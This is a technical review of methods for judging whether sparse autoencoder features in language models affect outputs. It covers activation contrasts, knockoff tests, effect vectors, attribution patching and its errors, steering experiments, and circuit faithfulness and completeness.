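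The 74% therefore includes many features that a few tokens affect only slightly. Even when the tokens clearly raise a feature's activation, they may not account for its full response to reasoning. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, injecting the tokens raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning texts. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning texts. A few features with very large activations probably dominate the averages.

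### Searching for counterexamples

The second experiment examined the context-dependent features, up to 20 per combination. Ma and colleagues gave another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, a feature's top tokens and some reasoning texts that activated it strongly. Gemini proposed a pattern the feature might be detecting. In each round, it then wrote five non-reasoning passages that should trigger the feature and five rewordings of the reasoning texts that should not.

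A passage counted as a false positive if the feature's activation exceeded half its maximum on the original reasoning texts. A rewording counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if it found three of each. Gemini then classified the feature using all the evidence.

None of the 248 features qualified as a reasoning feature, and Gemini rejected 236 of them with high confidence. None of a further 117 features from Llama-3.1-8B and the two Gemma-2 models qualified either. One rejected feature fired on sentences that begin with a purpose and continue with "first" and "need to". It responded to an explanation of how to caption images, but also to advice for hikers crossing a mountain pass.

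No feature survived, which is striking, but the test is very strict. A few deliberately chosen counterexamples can disqualify a feature that tracks reasoning well on most texts. Some of the counterexamples are debatable. One passage that supposedly contains no reasoning is a first-person plan for critiquing a novel, which many people would call reasoning. One rewording turned a writer's deliberation about which AI developments to discuss into a plain statement about current trends, so it seems to have removed some of the reasoning as well as its usual phrases. Running the same procedure on a feature known to track reasoning would help show whether the test is too strict.

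The experiments give good reason not to conclude that a feature is dedicated to reasoning just because it has a high contrast. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments don't rule out that the model represents reasoning across many features, or that some features respond to both a phrase and the reasoning around it.

Both experiments also change the input text and measure only whether the feature fires, so they don't measure how the feature affects the output. A feature that fires on "first, I need to" could still help the model produce the next step of a solution. Ma and colleagues tested effects on the output only in a small steering trial with three features.

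### Dummy features as controls

Contrastive scores treat each feature separately, so several features that fire on the same word can all rank highly. One remedy is to fit a single model to many features at once. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) keeps the 16 to 256 features that differ most between classes, fits a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, and ranks features by the size of their weights. Since the weights depend on how many features the regression includes, the paper uses each feature's median rank over several fits.

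This produces a ranking but no estimate of how many top features are mistakes. Model-X knockoffs, a statistical method from *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016), can provide one. The method treats a variable as null if it adds no information about the outcome once all the other variables are known. The false discovery rate is the expected share of null variables among those selected.

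The method creates a dummy copy, or knockoff, of every variable. Swapping any variable with its dummy must leave the joint distribution of all the variables and dummies unchanged, and the dummies must contain no information about the outcome beyond what the real variables provide. Each dummy therefore has the same correlations with the other variables as its original does, which makes it a fair control.

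Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this to SAE features. A penalised logistic regression predicts the label from the features and their dummies together. If β_i is a feature's weight and β̃_i is its dummy's weight, the statistic is

W_i = |β_i| − |β̃_i|

For a null feature, the dummy is just as likely as the original to get the larger weight, so W_i is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W_i at or below −t therefore estimates how many null features have W_i at or above t. To keep the false discovery rate below a target q, the method selects features with W_i ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest t for which

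(1 + number of features with W_i ≤ −t) / (number of features with W_i ≥ t) ≤ q

Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and a 32,768-feature autoencoder for one layer of Pythia-70M. Building the dummies requires an estimate of how all the features vary together, which isn't practical for 32,768 features with so few sentences. Enkhbayar therefore kept the 512 features with the highest average activation, less than 2% of the dictionary. With q at 0.1, the method selected 129 of them at a threshold τ of 0.158, so at most 11 features can have had a W_i of −0.158 or below.

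Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the 512 features carry no information relevant to sentiment. The method doesn't support this, because it can miss a relevant feature when the data are too weak to detect its contribution. The paper also reports that the selected features' average W was 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest. A large gap was inevitable, because the method selected features for having a high W.

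The 10% guarantee is also only approximate here, because it requires knowing the distribution of the features. Enkhbayar modelled them as Gaussian (bell-shaped), but SAE features are never negative and are often exactly zero, so Gaussian dummies don't closely resemble them. Candès and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that the method tolerates an estimated distribution, and they point out that unlabelled data can help to estimate it. A researcher can easily get unlabelled data for SAE features by running the model on any text, but more data wouldn't make a Gaussian the right shape. Enkhbayar also used a single random seed, and a different draw of dummies might have led to a different set of selected features.

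Pre-selecting features by activation can also discard rare but important ones, as Enkhbayar notes. The test then measures whether a feature adds information given the other 511 selected features rather than the whole dictionary, so a feature could pass only because it correlates with one that the first step discarded.

### Passing the test without affecting the model

Even with perfect dummies and the whole dictionary, a feature could pass and still have no effect on the model's output. Suppose feature u fires on words of praise and feature v on exclamation marks. Among sentences without words of praise, 60% of those with an exclamation mark are positive, compared with 40% of those without one. Feature v then adds information about the label even when u is known, so with enough sentences it should pass. But if later layers compute the model's sentiment output as 3u, ablating v doesn't change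 that output. The test measures how v relates to labels given by people who read the reviews, not how the model uses v. Enkhbayar acknowledges that statistical association doesn't imply causal importance.

A knockoff test can also make the opposite error and screen out features that the model uses. In the previous section's toy model, features a, b and c always have equal values, so each is redundant once the other two are known and all three are null. The test should therefore screen out the cues a and b along with the passenger c.

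Replacing the human label with the model's own output would bring the test closer to causation. If the record included everything that determines the output, a feature could add information only if the output depended on it. But the record would then need to contain every feature at every token and the reconstruction error. With 512 features, one that doesn't affect the output could still pass because it correlates with something missing from the record.

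### Cheap coverage

Screening by activation is fast because the number of model runs doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran their 300 prompts in about ten minutes on a laptop and computed statistics for all 24,576 features in under 30 seconds. Ablating every feature separately on every prompt would take about 7.4 million runs, or 170 days at the same speed. Skipping the runs in which the feature is already zero would save most of that time, but identifying those runs requires recording the activations first.

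Screening features by when they activate is useful for reducing a dictionary to a list short enough for slower tests. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses a contrast score to cut dictionaries of 16,384 to 131,072 features to 300 candidates, then discards those with too little effect on the output. This leaves between 75 and 300 features, depending on the model and autoencoder.

The saving depends on the screen keeping the features that matter. A screen like this would discard the toy model's feature d before anyone tried ablating it, because d is a constant precondition and so has zero contrast.

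## Screening features by what they change

A screen based on effect fingerprints would find the toy model's feature d. The simplest such screen compares the model's outputs with and without a feature on many inputs.

Each output is a list of logits, one for every word or word piece in the model's vocabulary. The model turns these into probabilities, and a higher logit means a likelier next word. The effect vector of feature i in context c is

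Δ_i(c) = (logits with feature i set to zero) − (logits with feature i kept)

A negative entry means the feature was making that word more likely. In Gemma-2-2B, each effect vector has 256,000 entries, so comparing features requires summarizing their vectors.

Averaging the effect vectors across contexts can hide a large effect. Suppose a feature helps a model copy a word from earlier in the prompt, and the vocabulary is just "apple", "car" and "dog". Removing the feature lowers the logit of the correct next word by 3. The effect vectors in three contexts, one for each word, are then (−3, 0, 0), (0, −3, 0) and (0, 0, −3). Their average is (−1, −1, −1), which lowers every logit equally and so leaves the probabilities unchanged. Judged by this average, the feature appears to do nothing, even though it supports the correct word in every context.

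### How consistent a feature's effects are

Hoang's method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, keeps the individual effect vectors and examines the shape of the cloud they form. Both runs use the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation, so neither includes the reconstruction error.

The first statistic is the average cosine between effect vectors from different contexts. With n contexts, this is

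C_i = (1 / (n(n − 1))) · Σ cos(Δ_i(c), Δ_i(c′)), summed over all ordered pairs with c ≠ c′

The score equals 1 if removing the feature always pushes the logits in the same direction. In the copying example it is 0, because the three vectors are at right angles. If two contexts push one way and two push exactly the opposite way, it is −1/3. Because a low score can have several causes, the method also checks for a single axis with effects in both directions, a few separate directions, and a low-dimensional space that contains most of the variation. It uses up to 64 contexts per feature and doesn't classify features with fewer than eight usable contexts.

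Hoang applied this to three autoencoders for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features, and compared two groups of features. Value-like features relate to stored facts. To find them, an optimisation procedure searched for a small set of features to copy between prompts about cities, so that the model would, for example, place Paris in Japan. Pointer-like features relate to operations on whatever the prompt contains. Hoang selected the ones that fired on at least 90% of examples in each of four tasks: copying a word, looking up a label, applying made-up rules such as "Every storpist is a stopin", and translating a word. (Translation also draws on stored knowledge.)

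Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features with enough contexts had effects in one consistent direction. Three of the 239 pointer-like selections did. A feature counts as a separate selection for each task that selected it. Value-like effects more often had some low-dimensional structure, in 14% to 36% of eligible features depending on the autoencoder. Only three pointer-like selections had effects confined to a low-dimensional space.

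The difference between the groups fits the copying example, where the affected word changes with the prompt. But Hoang chose one group by intervention and the other by activation, so some of the difference may come from the selection method. Most features in both groups were "diffuse" or had no defined shape, and the counts depend on thresholds that Hoang describes as reporting choices.

A feature without a consistent direction can still matter. Hoang ablated each set of pointer-like features together at the last token of the prompt, this time keeping the reconstruction error. The controls were 20 random sets of the same size, made up of features that fired about as often and as strongly. The table gives the accuracy after ablating the selected features, with the average for the controls in brackets. Accuracy before ablation was 100% because the test used only prompts the model had answered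 correctly.

| Task | ReLU autoencoder | TopK autoencoder | Matryoshka autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | 95.7% (98.3%) | 65.1% (95.7%) | 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Looking up a label | 76.5% (93.4%) | 18.4% (93.6%) | 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Applying made-up rules | 71.3% (94.4%) | 47.1% (95.7%) | 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translating a word | 89.9% (98.7%) | 72.9% (98.2%) | 66.0% (97.5%) |

The drops range from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, and each is larger than the average drop for its controls. Some of the sets were tiny, and ablating just nine features caused the fall to 18.4% in the label task. Like d in the toy model, these features fire on nearly every prompt of a task whatever the answer, so they would probably have a low activation contrast between prompts with different answers. The joint ablations show that each set contributes, but some features in a set could contribute nothing.

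### Looking for absorbed features

Effect vectors also provide a way to compare two features. One hope was that this would reveal absorption, a flaw in which a general feature fails to fire on particular cases because a more specific feature fires on them instead.

Suppose a model represents "starts with s" and "is the word *short*" as two directions at right angles. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction would need two active features on the word "short". It needs only one if the "short" feature adds both directions and the "starts with s" feature fires on every s-word except "short". The reconstruction is just as good and the code is sparser, but anyone using the "starts with s" feature to find s-words will miss "short".

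The two features never fire on the same token. Ablating the "short" feature removes both directions, (1, 1), while ablating the other removes only (0, 1), so their effects have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Absorbed features might therefore show up as pairs that never fire together but have similar effects.

A 2025 attempt on Gemma-2-2B searched for such pairs by measuring each feature's effects on the features of a later autoencoder, but it didn't work well. Some of the pairs seemed unrelated, and others fired together once someone wrote a suitable prompt, even though the search had used about a million prompts. Features for single words caused another problem. A "Barack" feature and an "Obama" feature can't fire on the same token and may well have similar effects, but neither has absorbed the other. The similarity scores didn't separate into two groups, and pairs that looked like absorption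 appeared at both ends of the range.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Attribution patching uses one forward and one backward pass per prompt to estimate the effect of ablating each feature, so it doesn't need a separate run for every feature.

Let m again be a metric such as the logit of "are" minus that of "is". Changing feature i from z_i to z_i′ moves the activation h by (z_i′ − z_i)d_i. The gradient ∇m lists how fast m changes as each entry of h changes. If m is roughly a straight line over the distance of the edit, then

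m(after the edit) − m(before) ≈ (z_i′ − z_i)(∇m · d_i)

Ablation sets z_i′ to 0, so the estimate is −z_i(∇m · d_i). If a feature has value 3 and m rises by 0.5 for each unit of its direction, ablating it should lower m by about 1.5. The gradient is the same for every feature at a given token, so after the backward pass each additional feature requires only a dot product.

In practice, software often computes the gradient with respect to the feature values directly. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, does this by feeding the model h + ĥ − ĥ, where ĥ is the reconstruction and the gradient calculation treats the second ĥ as a constant. The two reconstructions cancel, so the model runs exactly as before, but the gradient can still pass through the first one to the features. The score for a feature is then

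A_i = average over prompts of Σ_t (∂m/∂z_{i,t})(z_{i,t} on the original prompt − z_{i,t} on the altered prompt)

with t running over the relevant tokens. In a version of GPT-2 small with some extra training, on a task like the "John gives a drink to" prompts, 48 of 1,612 active features accounted for half of the total absolute attribution. It took 343 to reach 90%.

The saving applies to one choice of m at a time. A full effect vector for Gemma-2-2B would need a backward pass for each of its 256,000 logits. Fast screens therefore record one number per feature and input, and the researcher must decide in advance which output to measure.

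### When the estimate fails

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) shows how linear estimates can fail, using the curve f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which flattens out as x grows. Moving from x = 1 to x = 0 lowers f by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so the linear estimate misses almost the entire change. At x = 0 the slope is 5, so the estimate for moving to x = 1 is about five times the actual change.

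Attention can flatten out in the same way. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight between 0 and 1, computed from a score. If a token's weight is 0.001, raising its score by 6.9 increases the weight to about 0.5, but the linear estimate predicts a gain of only 0.007 because the weight initially grows by about 0.001 per unit of score. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) derives the general rule that a small weight α becomes large only after the score changes by about log(1/α). *AtP* (2024) proposes computing the change in attention weights exactly and using the linear estimate only for the rest of the model. This correction is for edits to the vectors a head uses to compute its scores. Applying it to an SAE feature in the residual stream would take more work, since the feature can affect the scores of many later heads at once.

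*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact effects for connections between model components and found a fairly weak relationship (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which the paper takes as a sign that the estimates are about twice as large as the true effects. The slope doesn't show this, because noisy estimates of the right overall size would produce about the same one. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, and when two sets of scores are equally spread, the slope of an ordinary regression between them equals their correlation. For a few outlying connections, the paper did confirm overestimation directly by making the edit gradually and plotting the curve.

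Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error mathematically. For an edit δ to the activation,

true effect = ∇m · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Computing the second term takes one more backward pass and often removes much of the error. In the curve above, moving from x = 0 to x = 0.1 changes f by 0.393. The linear estimate is 0.5, and adding the second term gives 0.375.

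The correction can make the estimate worse on large edits. For the full move from 0 to 1, it gives −7.5, much further from the true 0.993 than the uncorrected estimate of 5. Splitting the move into five steps and correcting each one gives 0.79.

Zhang and Wang saw the same pattern in language models. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

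| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, name completion | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, name completion | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On factual recall, the correction left most of the error in place. Most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network, not from the edited component. When Zhang and Wang corrected a neuron's estimate using only that neuron's curvature, the error exceeded 750%.

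Errors like these can change which components a screen selects. One attention head in GPT-2 small ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction raised it to 12th.

To spot such cases without running the exact test, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by that of the first-order estimate. On Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 for this ratio caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those were that far off. The experiments were mainly on attention heads and neurons, so the error rates may differ for SAE features.

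In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) compared attribution scores with exact patching on 1,000 SAE features of Gemma-2-2B. The correlation was 0.84 overall and above 0.95 among the top 5%, which is reassuring for a screen meant only to find the strongest features. The scores agreed much less with ablation. The correlation was 0.36 for setting features to zero and 0.19 for setting them to their averages, and the 0.19 was not clearly different from zero. The 0.36 is odd because their score multiplies the gradient by the feature's full value, which is the formula for estimating the effect of setting the feature to zero. Anyone screening for features to ablate should check a sample by ablating them.

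### Wider dictionaries

Sarkar and Deka used these scores to test whether larger dictionaries contain more features that affect the output. They compared seven autoencoders for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 to 1,048,576 features each. To score a feature, they multiplied its activation by the gradient of a metric that measures how far the model's output probabilities move, took the absolute value, and averaged over 200 prompts.

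They set the threshold so that the top 2% of features in the smallest dictionary (328 features) counted as causal, and used the same threshold for the larger dictionaries.

| | 16,384 features | 1,048,576 features | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that fire on more than 1 in 10,000 tokens | 15,973 | 249,566 | 15.6-fold |
| Features above the causal threshold | 328 | 1,427 | 4.35-fold |

The share of firing features that passed the threshold fell from 2.1% to 0.6%, so someone screening a wide dictionary has many more candidates to check for each one with a large average effect.

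Sarkar and Deka interpret the gap as evidence that a layer has a limited number of directions that affect the output, and that a wide enough dictionary uses them up. But the score is an average over prompts, so a feature can also score low because it is rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 2% of prompts and scores 1 each time, for an average of 0.02. A wider dictionary might split it into two features, each active on 1% of prompts with an average of 0.01. If the threshold is 0.015, the number of causal features falls from one to zero, although the model hasn't changed and the two features together do everything the original did. Sarkar and Deka suspect roughly this kind of splitting at a width of 65,536, where the causal count dipped, but they lacked the saved data to test it properly.

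Their estimate of the limit, 1,990 directions, is too uncertain to settle the matter, because its 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130 and the layer has only 2,304 dimensions.

They also checked the scores against 56 features that Marks and colleagues had identified as a circuit for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The top 1% of features by attribution included 24 of them, the top 2% included 43, and the top 5% included 55. This check is partly circular, because Marks and colleagues also used attribution to choose features. Still, a cutoff that looks generous can discard features in an established circuit.

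### The same kind of feature in different models

Features for single words are convenient to test because it is clear which logit to measure. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3.9 million features from six models and three families of autoencoder. To count as a single-word feature, a feature had to respond much more strongly to one word than to any other. In GPT-2 small, only 364 of about 295,000 features qualified, and 91% of those were in the first layer.

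For the ablations, they chose features whose decoder direction was unusually close to the embedding of one word (the model's input vector for that word). They set each feature to zero wherever it fired in 4,096 passages of web text and recorded the change in that word's logit. As controls, they ablated other features of similar activation strength from the same autoencoder. In 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and autoencoder, ablating the chosen features lowered their words' logits significantly more than ablating the controls did.

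Many of the effects were small. Features for ordinary nouns made up about half of those tested, and ablating one lowered its word's logit by 0.063 on average. If the other logits stayed the same, this would reduce the word's odds by about 6%. Features for numbers had larger effects, with an average drop of 0.522, which would reduce the odds by 41%.

How Cho and colleagues chose the features also makes a drop more likely. Gemma-2 and GPT-2 use the same vectors to embed input words and to score output words, so a feature that resembles a word's embedding tends to raise that word's logit directly. Cho and colleagues therefore compared the chosen features with others that were equally close to an embedding, and the difference remained significant in eight of the nine cases.

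Effects also varied with depth. In Gemma-2-2B with the GemmaScope autoencoders, the average drop was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last, but ablating early features caused more disruption in the layers that followed. Sarkar and Deka's scores, which cover the whole output distribution, showed the opposite trend to the average drop. The score needed to reach the top 2% was 20 times lower in layer 23 than in layer 1. A single threshold across layers would therefore favour late features if applied to the drop, and early features if applied to Sarkar and Deka's scores.

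Cho and colleagues emphasise differences between autoencoder families. After each ablation, they converted the activation at that layer directly into logits and checked whether the word's rank stayed within twice its original value. It did for 96% to 98% of LlamaScope features, compared with 62% to 71% of GemmaScope features on the two Gemma-2 models. They conclude that LlamaScope features are redundant, so other features compensate when one is removed. But removing a feature with a small effect would also keep the rank within that limit, even if no other feature compensated. They also tested LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, so the difference may come from the models rather than the autoencoders. On the small Gemma-3-1B, the figure for GemmaScope was 91%, close to those for LlamaScope.

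A significant result for a whole layer doesn't show that any particular feature in it matters causally. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera proposes testing features individually. Each feature starts with an evidence score of 1, and each pair of runs, one with the feature and one without, multiplies the score by some factor. The factors are designed so that if the feature fails the causal criterion, its score doesn't grow on average and so has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A researcher can therefore stop testing whenever the evidence is strong enough.

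To keep the false discovery rate among N features below q, the method accepts the k highest-scoring features, where k is the largest number for which all k of them score at least N/(qk). With 16,384 features and q = 0.1, accepting 100 features would require each to score at least 1,638.4. The false discovery rate stays below q even if the features' scores depend on one another, as they usually will when the features come from the same model and prompts.

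### One edit is only one point on a curve

Ablation measures the effect of removing a feature at its natural strength. Amplifying the feature or reversing its direction can have a different kind of effect. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports this for a feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model. The feature's label came from the texts that activated it most strongly, in which the model says it has no human experience because it is an AI.

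If the label described the feature's effect, steering towards the feature should have produced more disclaimers. Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. Adding 1,000 times the feature's direction reduced this to zero. At 500 times, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead of giving disclaimers. Michael Riegler and Birk Torpmann-Hagen conclude in their paper that the label describes when the feature fires, not what happens across the whole range of steering strengths.

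The finding depends on the steered text still being coherent. On Qwen3-1.7B, only a minority of samples steered at 500 were fully coherent. The usual automatic checks for loops and abnormal lengths found no problems, even in settings where word variety had fallen to a third of normal. In a cleaner example, on Gemma-2-2B, steering a disclaimer feature by −200 replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we".

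The experimenters also steered three Qwen features together. Subtracting any one feature's direction, scaled by 500, left unrelated answers intact, such as a recipe for tomato soup. Subtracting all three at once produced recipes with placeholders where the ingredients should be. A strict detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 such answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the experimenters pushed the activation equally far in random directions. The damage therefore depends on the particular directions, and testing each feature separately at that strength would have missed it.

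The paper calls the three features jointly necessary, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The combined push had a length of about 955, more than the average length of the activations on generated tokens (about 840), so it did far more than remove the features. Setting all three to zero would test more directly whether they are necessary.

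## Keeping or swapping sets of features to see whether the behaviour returns

Editing features one at a time can miss what they do together, as when recipes broke only after the experimenters subtracted all three directions. A substitution test measures how much of the behaviour a whole set of features can restore.

The three main designs are to replace the whole activation with its reconstruction, to keep a chosen set of features and ablate the rest, and to copy the values of a set of features from a run on one prompt into a run on another. The designs have different baselines, so a recovery of 0.9 means something different in each.

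### Replacing the whole activation

Here the set is the entire dictionary. The researcher replaces the activation h with the reconstruction ĥ at every token, which drops the reconstruction error, and runs the later layers. The usual metric is cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Lower cross-entropy means better prediction. The usual baseline sets the activation to zero, which raises cross-entropy. Recovery is the share of that rise that the reconstruction avoids.

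A high score shows that the reconstruction retains most of what the later layers need to predict text, but it doesn't show which features matter.

High scores are also easy to get, because the score uses zeroing a whole layer as its baseline, and that ruins the model's predictions. Results in *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) imply that zeroing the layer raises cross-entropy by about 6.6. An autoencoder that raised cross-entropy by 0.1, which cuts the typical probability of the right word by about 10%, would still score about 98%.

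Their own autoencoder recovers more than 100%. For each token, they use attribution scores to choose which of layers 3 to 11 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, matters most for predicting the next word. They then train a single autoencoder on the activations from the chosen layers. In testing, they write each reconstruction back into the layer that the original activation came from.

The table compares this, at a single layer, with a TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the largest feature values. Each autoencoder has 64 active features per token. KL divergence measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the intact model's.

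| Autoencoder | Change in cross-entropy | Recovery | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | −0.20 | 1.03 | 495 |
| ScopeSAE with its decoder retrained to match the model | +0.07 | 0.99 | 98 |
| TopK at layer 11 | +0.10 | below 1 | 109 |

Recovery can reach 103% because the score compares the model's predictions with the text. It rises when an edit makes the model better at predicting text, even if the edited model behaves less like the original, so it doesn't measure the share of the mechanism that the features capture. ScopeSAE has the highest recovery in the table, but its output is also the furthest from the intact model's. When Zeng and colleagues retrained the decoder to bring the output closer to the intact model's, recovery fell.

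They trace the gain to what the autoencoder leaves out. They split the reconstruction error into a part along the gradient of the correct word's log-probability and a part perpendicular to it. Adding the perpendicular part back to the reconstruction raised cross-entropy from 3.778 to 4.108, while adding the other part lowered it to 3.667. They chose the layer using the next word, which could have leaked the answer, but the gain was almost the same when they used the model's own top prediction instead (0.206, compared with 0.197).

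This could make the autoencoder more useful for some purposes. But someone explaining the model needs to explain its mistakes too, and the intact model uses the part that ScopeSAE drops. Replacing cross-entropy with KL divergence in the recovery formula would prevent recovery from exceeding 1, because KL divergence is zero for the intact model and never negative.

A score is also hard to judge without knowing what a good dictionary would get. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built a reference dictionary for GPT-2 small, using name-completion prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They described each prompt by three attributes: the answer (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two names comes first.

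Their supervised dictionary has one direction for each value of each attribute. The direction for "the answer is Mary" is

u(answer = Mary) = (average h on prompts whose answer is Mary) − (average h on all prompts)

Each reconstructed activation is the overall average plus the three directions that describe the prompt. The experiment used these reconstructions for groups of attention heads that earlier research had identified as steps in the task.

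Their first test replaces the activations at one of these steps with reconstructions. The metric m is the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name, which averages about 3.3 in the intact model. They compute two scores:

sufficiency = m(ĥ) / m(h)

necessity = 1 − |m(h̄ + e) − m(h̄)| / |m(h) − m(h̄)|

Here h̄ is the average activation and e is the reconstruction error. The necessity score shows whether the error contains information needed for the task. Suppose the model scores 0.3 with only the average activation and 0.9 with the error added. The error then restores 0.6 of the 3.0 gap, so necessity is 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8.

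The sufficiency score doesn't subtract a baseline. If the model still scored 1.65 with average activations at some step, a dictionary that always returned the average would get a sufficiency score of 0.5 at that step, even though its output contains no information about the prompt.

The supervised dictionary did well on both scores. Autoencoders trained on the task's own prompts did significantly worse, though not disastrously, and those trained on general web text did worse still.

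Even a perfect result wouldn't show that a dictionary separates the three attributes. In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) describe the extreme case of an autoencoder with a separate feature for every combination of answer, repeated name and order. It could reconstruct each prompt almost perfectly with one active feature, but it would need about 100,000 features, and none of them would represent "the answer is Mary" on its own.

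### Keeping a set and ablating the rest

To test a set of features S, the researcher keeps S and ablates the rest. The baseline is the model with every candidate feature ablated. A high score shows that S is enough to produce most of the behaviour when the other features are held at zero or at their averages.

Researchers usually rank the features, keep the top k and plot recovery against k. The toy model for "are" and "is" shows how much the ranking can matter. Its output is 4 · min(1, a + b) · d, and c has no effect. With ablated features set to zero, recovery on "Those teachers" is as follows:

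| Order in which features join the set | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d, a, b, c | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| a, b, c, d | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The upper row could come from ranking features by ablation loss, and the lower row from ranking them by activation contrast. A comparison of two rankings should use the same k for both, because a larger set usually recovers more of the behaviour under any ranking.

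A curve like this scores sets of features, not the individual features in them. The set {a, c, d} recovers 100% even though c is a passenger. Removing each feature in turn would reveal that c is a passenger, but the same test on {a, b, d} would wrongly suggest that a and b are passengers too, because they are redundant with each other.

Marks and colleagues applied this design to SAE features, following earlier work on attention heads. Their sets, which they call circuits, span many layers. Each node in a circuit is a feature or a reconstruction error at a particular token position. They choose nodes by their indirect effect on the choice of verb, which they estimate with gradients. They then measure faithfulness (functional recovery with mean ablation) on sentence pairs they hadn't used to find the circuit. The sentences have four grammatical structures, from "The parents" to "The athlete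 that the managers like".

They also built circuits from neurons, using the same method, to see how many units each kind of circuit needed.

| Model | Feature nodes that recover most of the performance | Neurons that recover half |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | about 100 | about 1,500 |
| Gemma-2-2B | about 500 | about 50,000 |

This is good evidence that features are a more compact unit than neurons for this task. It doesn't compare ways of choosing features, because both circuits were chosen using the same kind of estimate. The node counts also make the features look a little more compact than they are, because a reconstruction error counts as one node even though it is a whole vector, and the circuits depend heavily on the residual-stream errors. The evaluation leaves out the first third of each circuit, because early features respond to specific words and the test sentences contain different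 words.

The circuits that people can read are smaller and recover much less of the model's performance. For sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees", Marks and colleagues annotated a circuit of 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and another of 223 nodes in Gemma-2-2B. They found features that detect whether the subject is plural, features that detect the start or end of the clause after the subject, and features that promote the matching verb form. Together these features form a plausible route to the right verb, but each circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning that it restores about a fifth of the performance by itself.

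The completeness score is the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, and its ideal value is 0. Ablating a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with all the reconstruction errors left in place. The same result required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B.

A completeness score of 0, the ideal, doesn't guarantee that the circuit is complete. In the toy model under zero ablation, a circuit containing only d scores 0 because a, b and c recover nothing without d. But d alone also recovers nothing. A circuit can therefore get a perfect completeness score just by including a single bottleneck, so completeness needs to be read together with faithfulness.

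A faithful circuit may still be a poor explanation. On the online forum LessWrong, David describes a replication of Marks and colleagues' method on GPT-2 small, using five short prompts. For each prompt, the test was whether the most important feature just before the output promoted the word to which the model gave the highest probability. Only two did. After "Copyright (C", the top feature promoted closing parentheses, as it should. After "Make America Great", where the model gives "Again" a probability of 95%, the top feature promoted capitalised transition words. (After "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", it promoted the surnames of various Michaels, which seems closer to a success than the count suggests.)

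For the two successes, David traced the top feature back one step, to the features that influenced it most. Most had no clear meaning, and the same "casual exclamations" feature appeared in both cases. David concludes that circuits of this kind can't fully explain how the model chooses a word, and suspects the remedy is a dictionary spanning several layers.

The replication doesn't include faithfulness or completeness scores, so these circuits may have recovered the behaviour well. It also used single prompts without contrasting ones, so features that support any fluent continuation can rank alongside features for the specific word. Pairing "The teacher" with "The teachers" cancels out much of what the two prompts share.

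Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026) compare selection methods at equal set sizes in *Correcting Influence*. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to answer multiple-choice questions, then inserted an autoencoder at a middle layer of each. The models ran on the autoencoder's reconstructions throughout, which lowered accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 72.8% to 70.4% for Llama and from 77.6% to 76.8% for Qwen.

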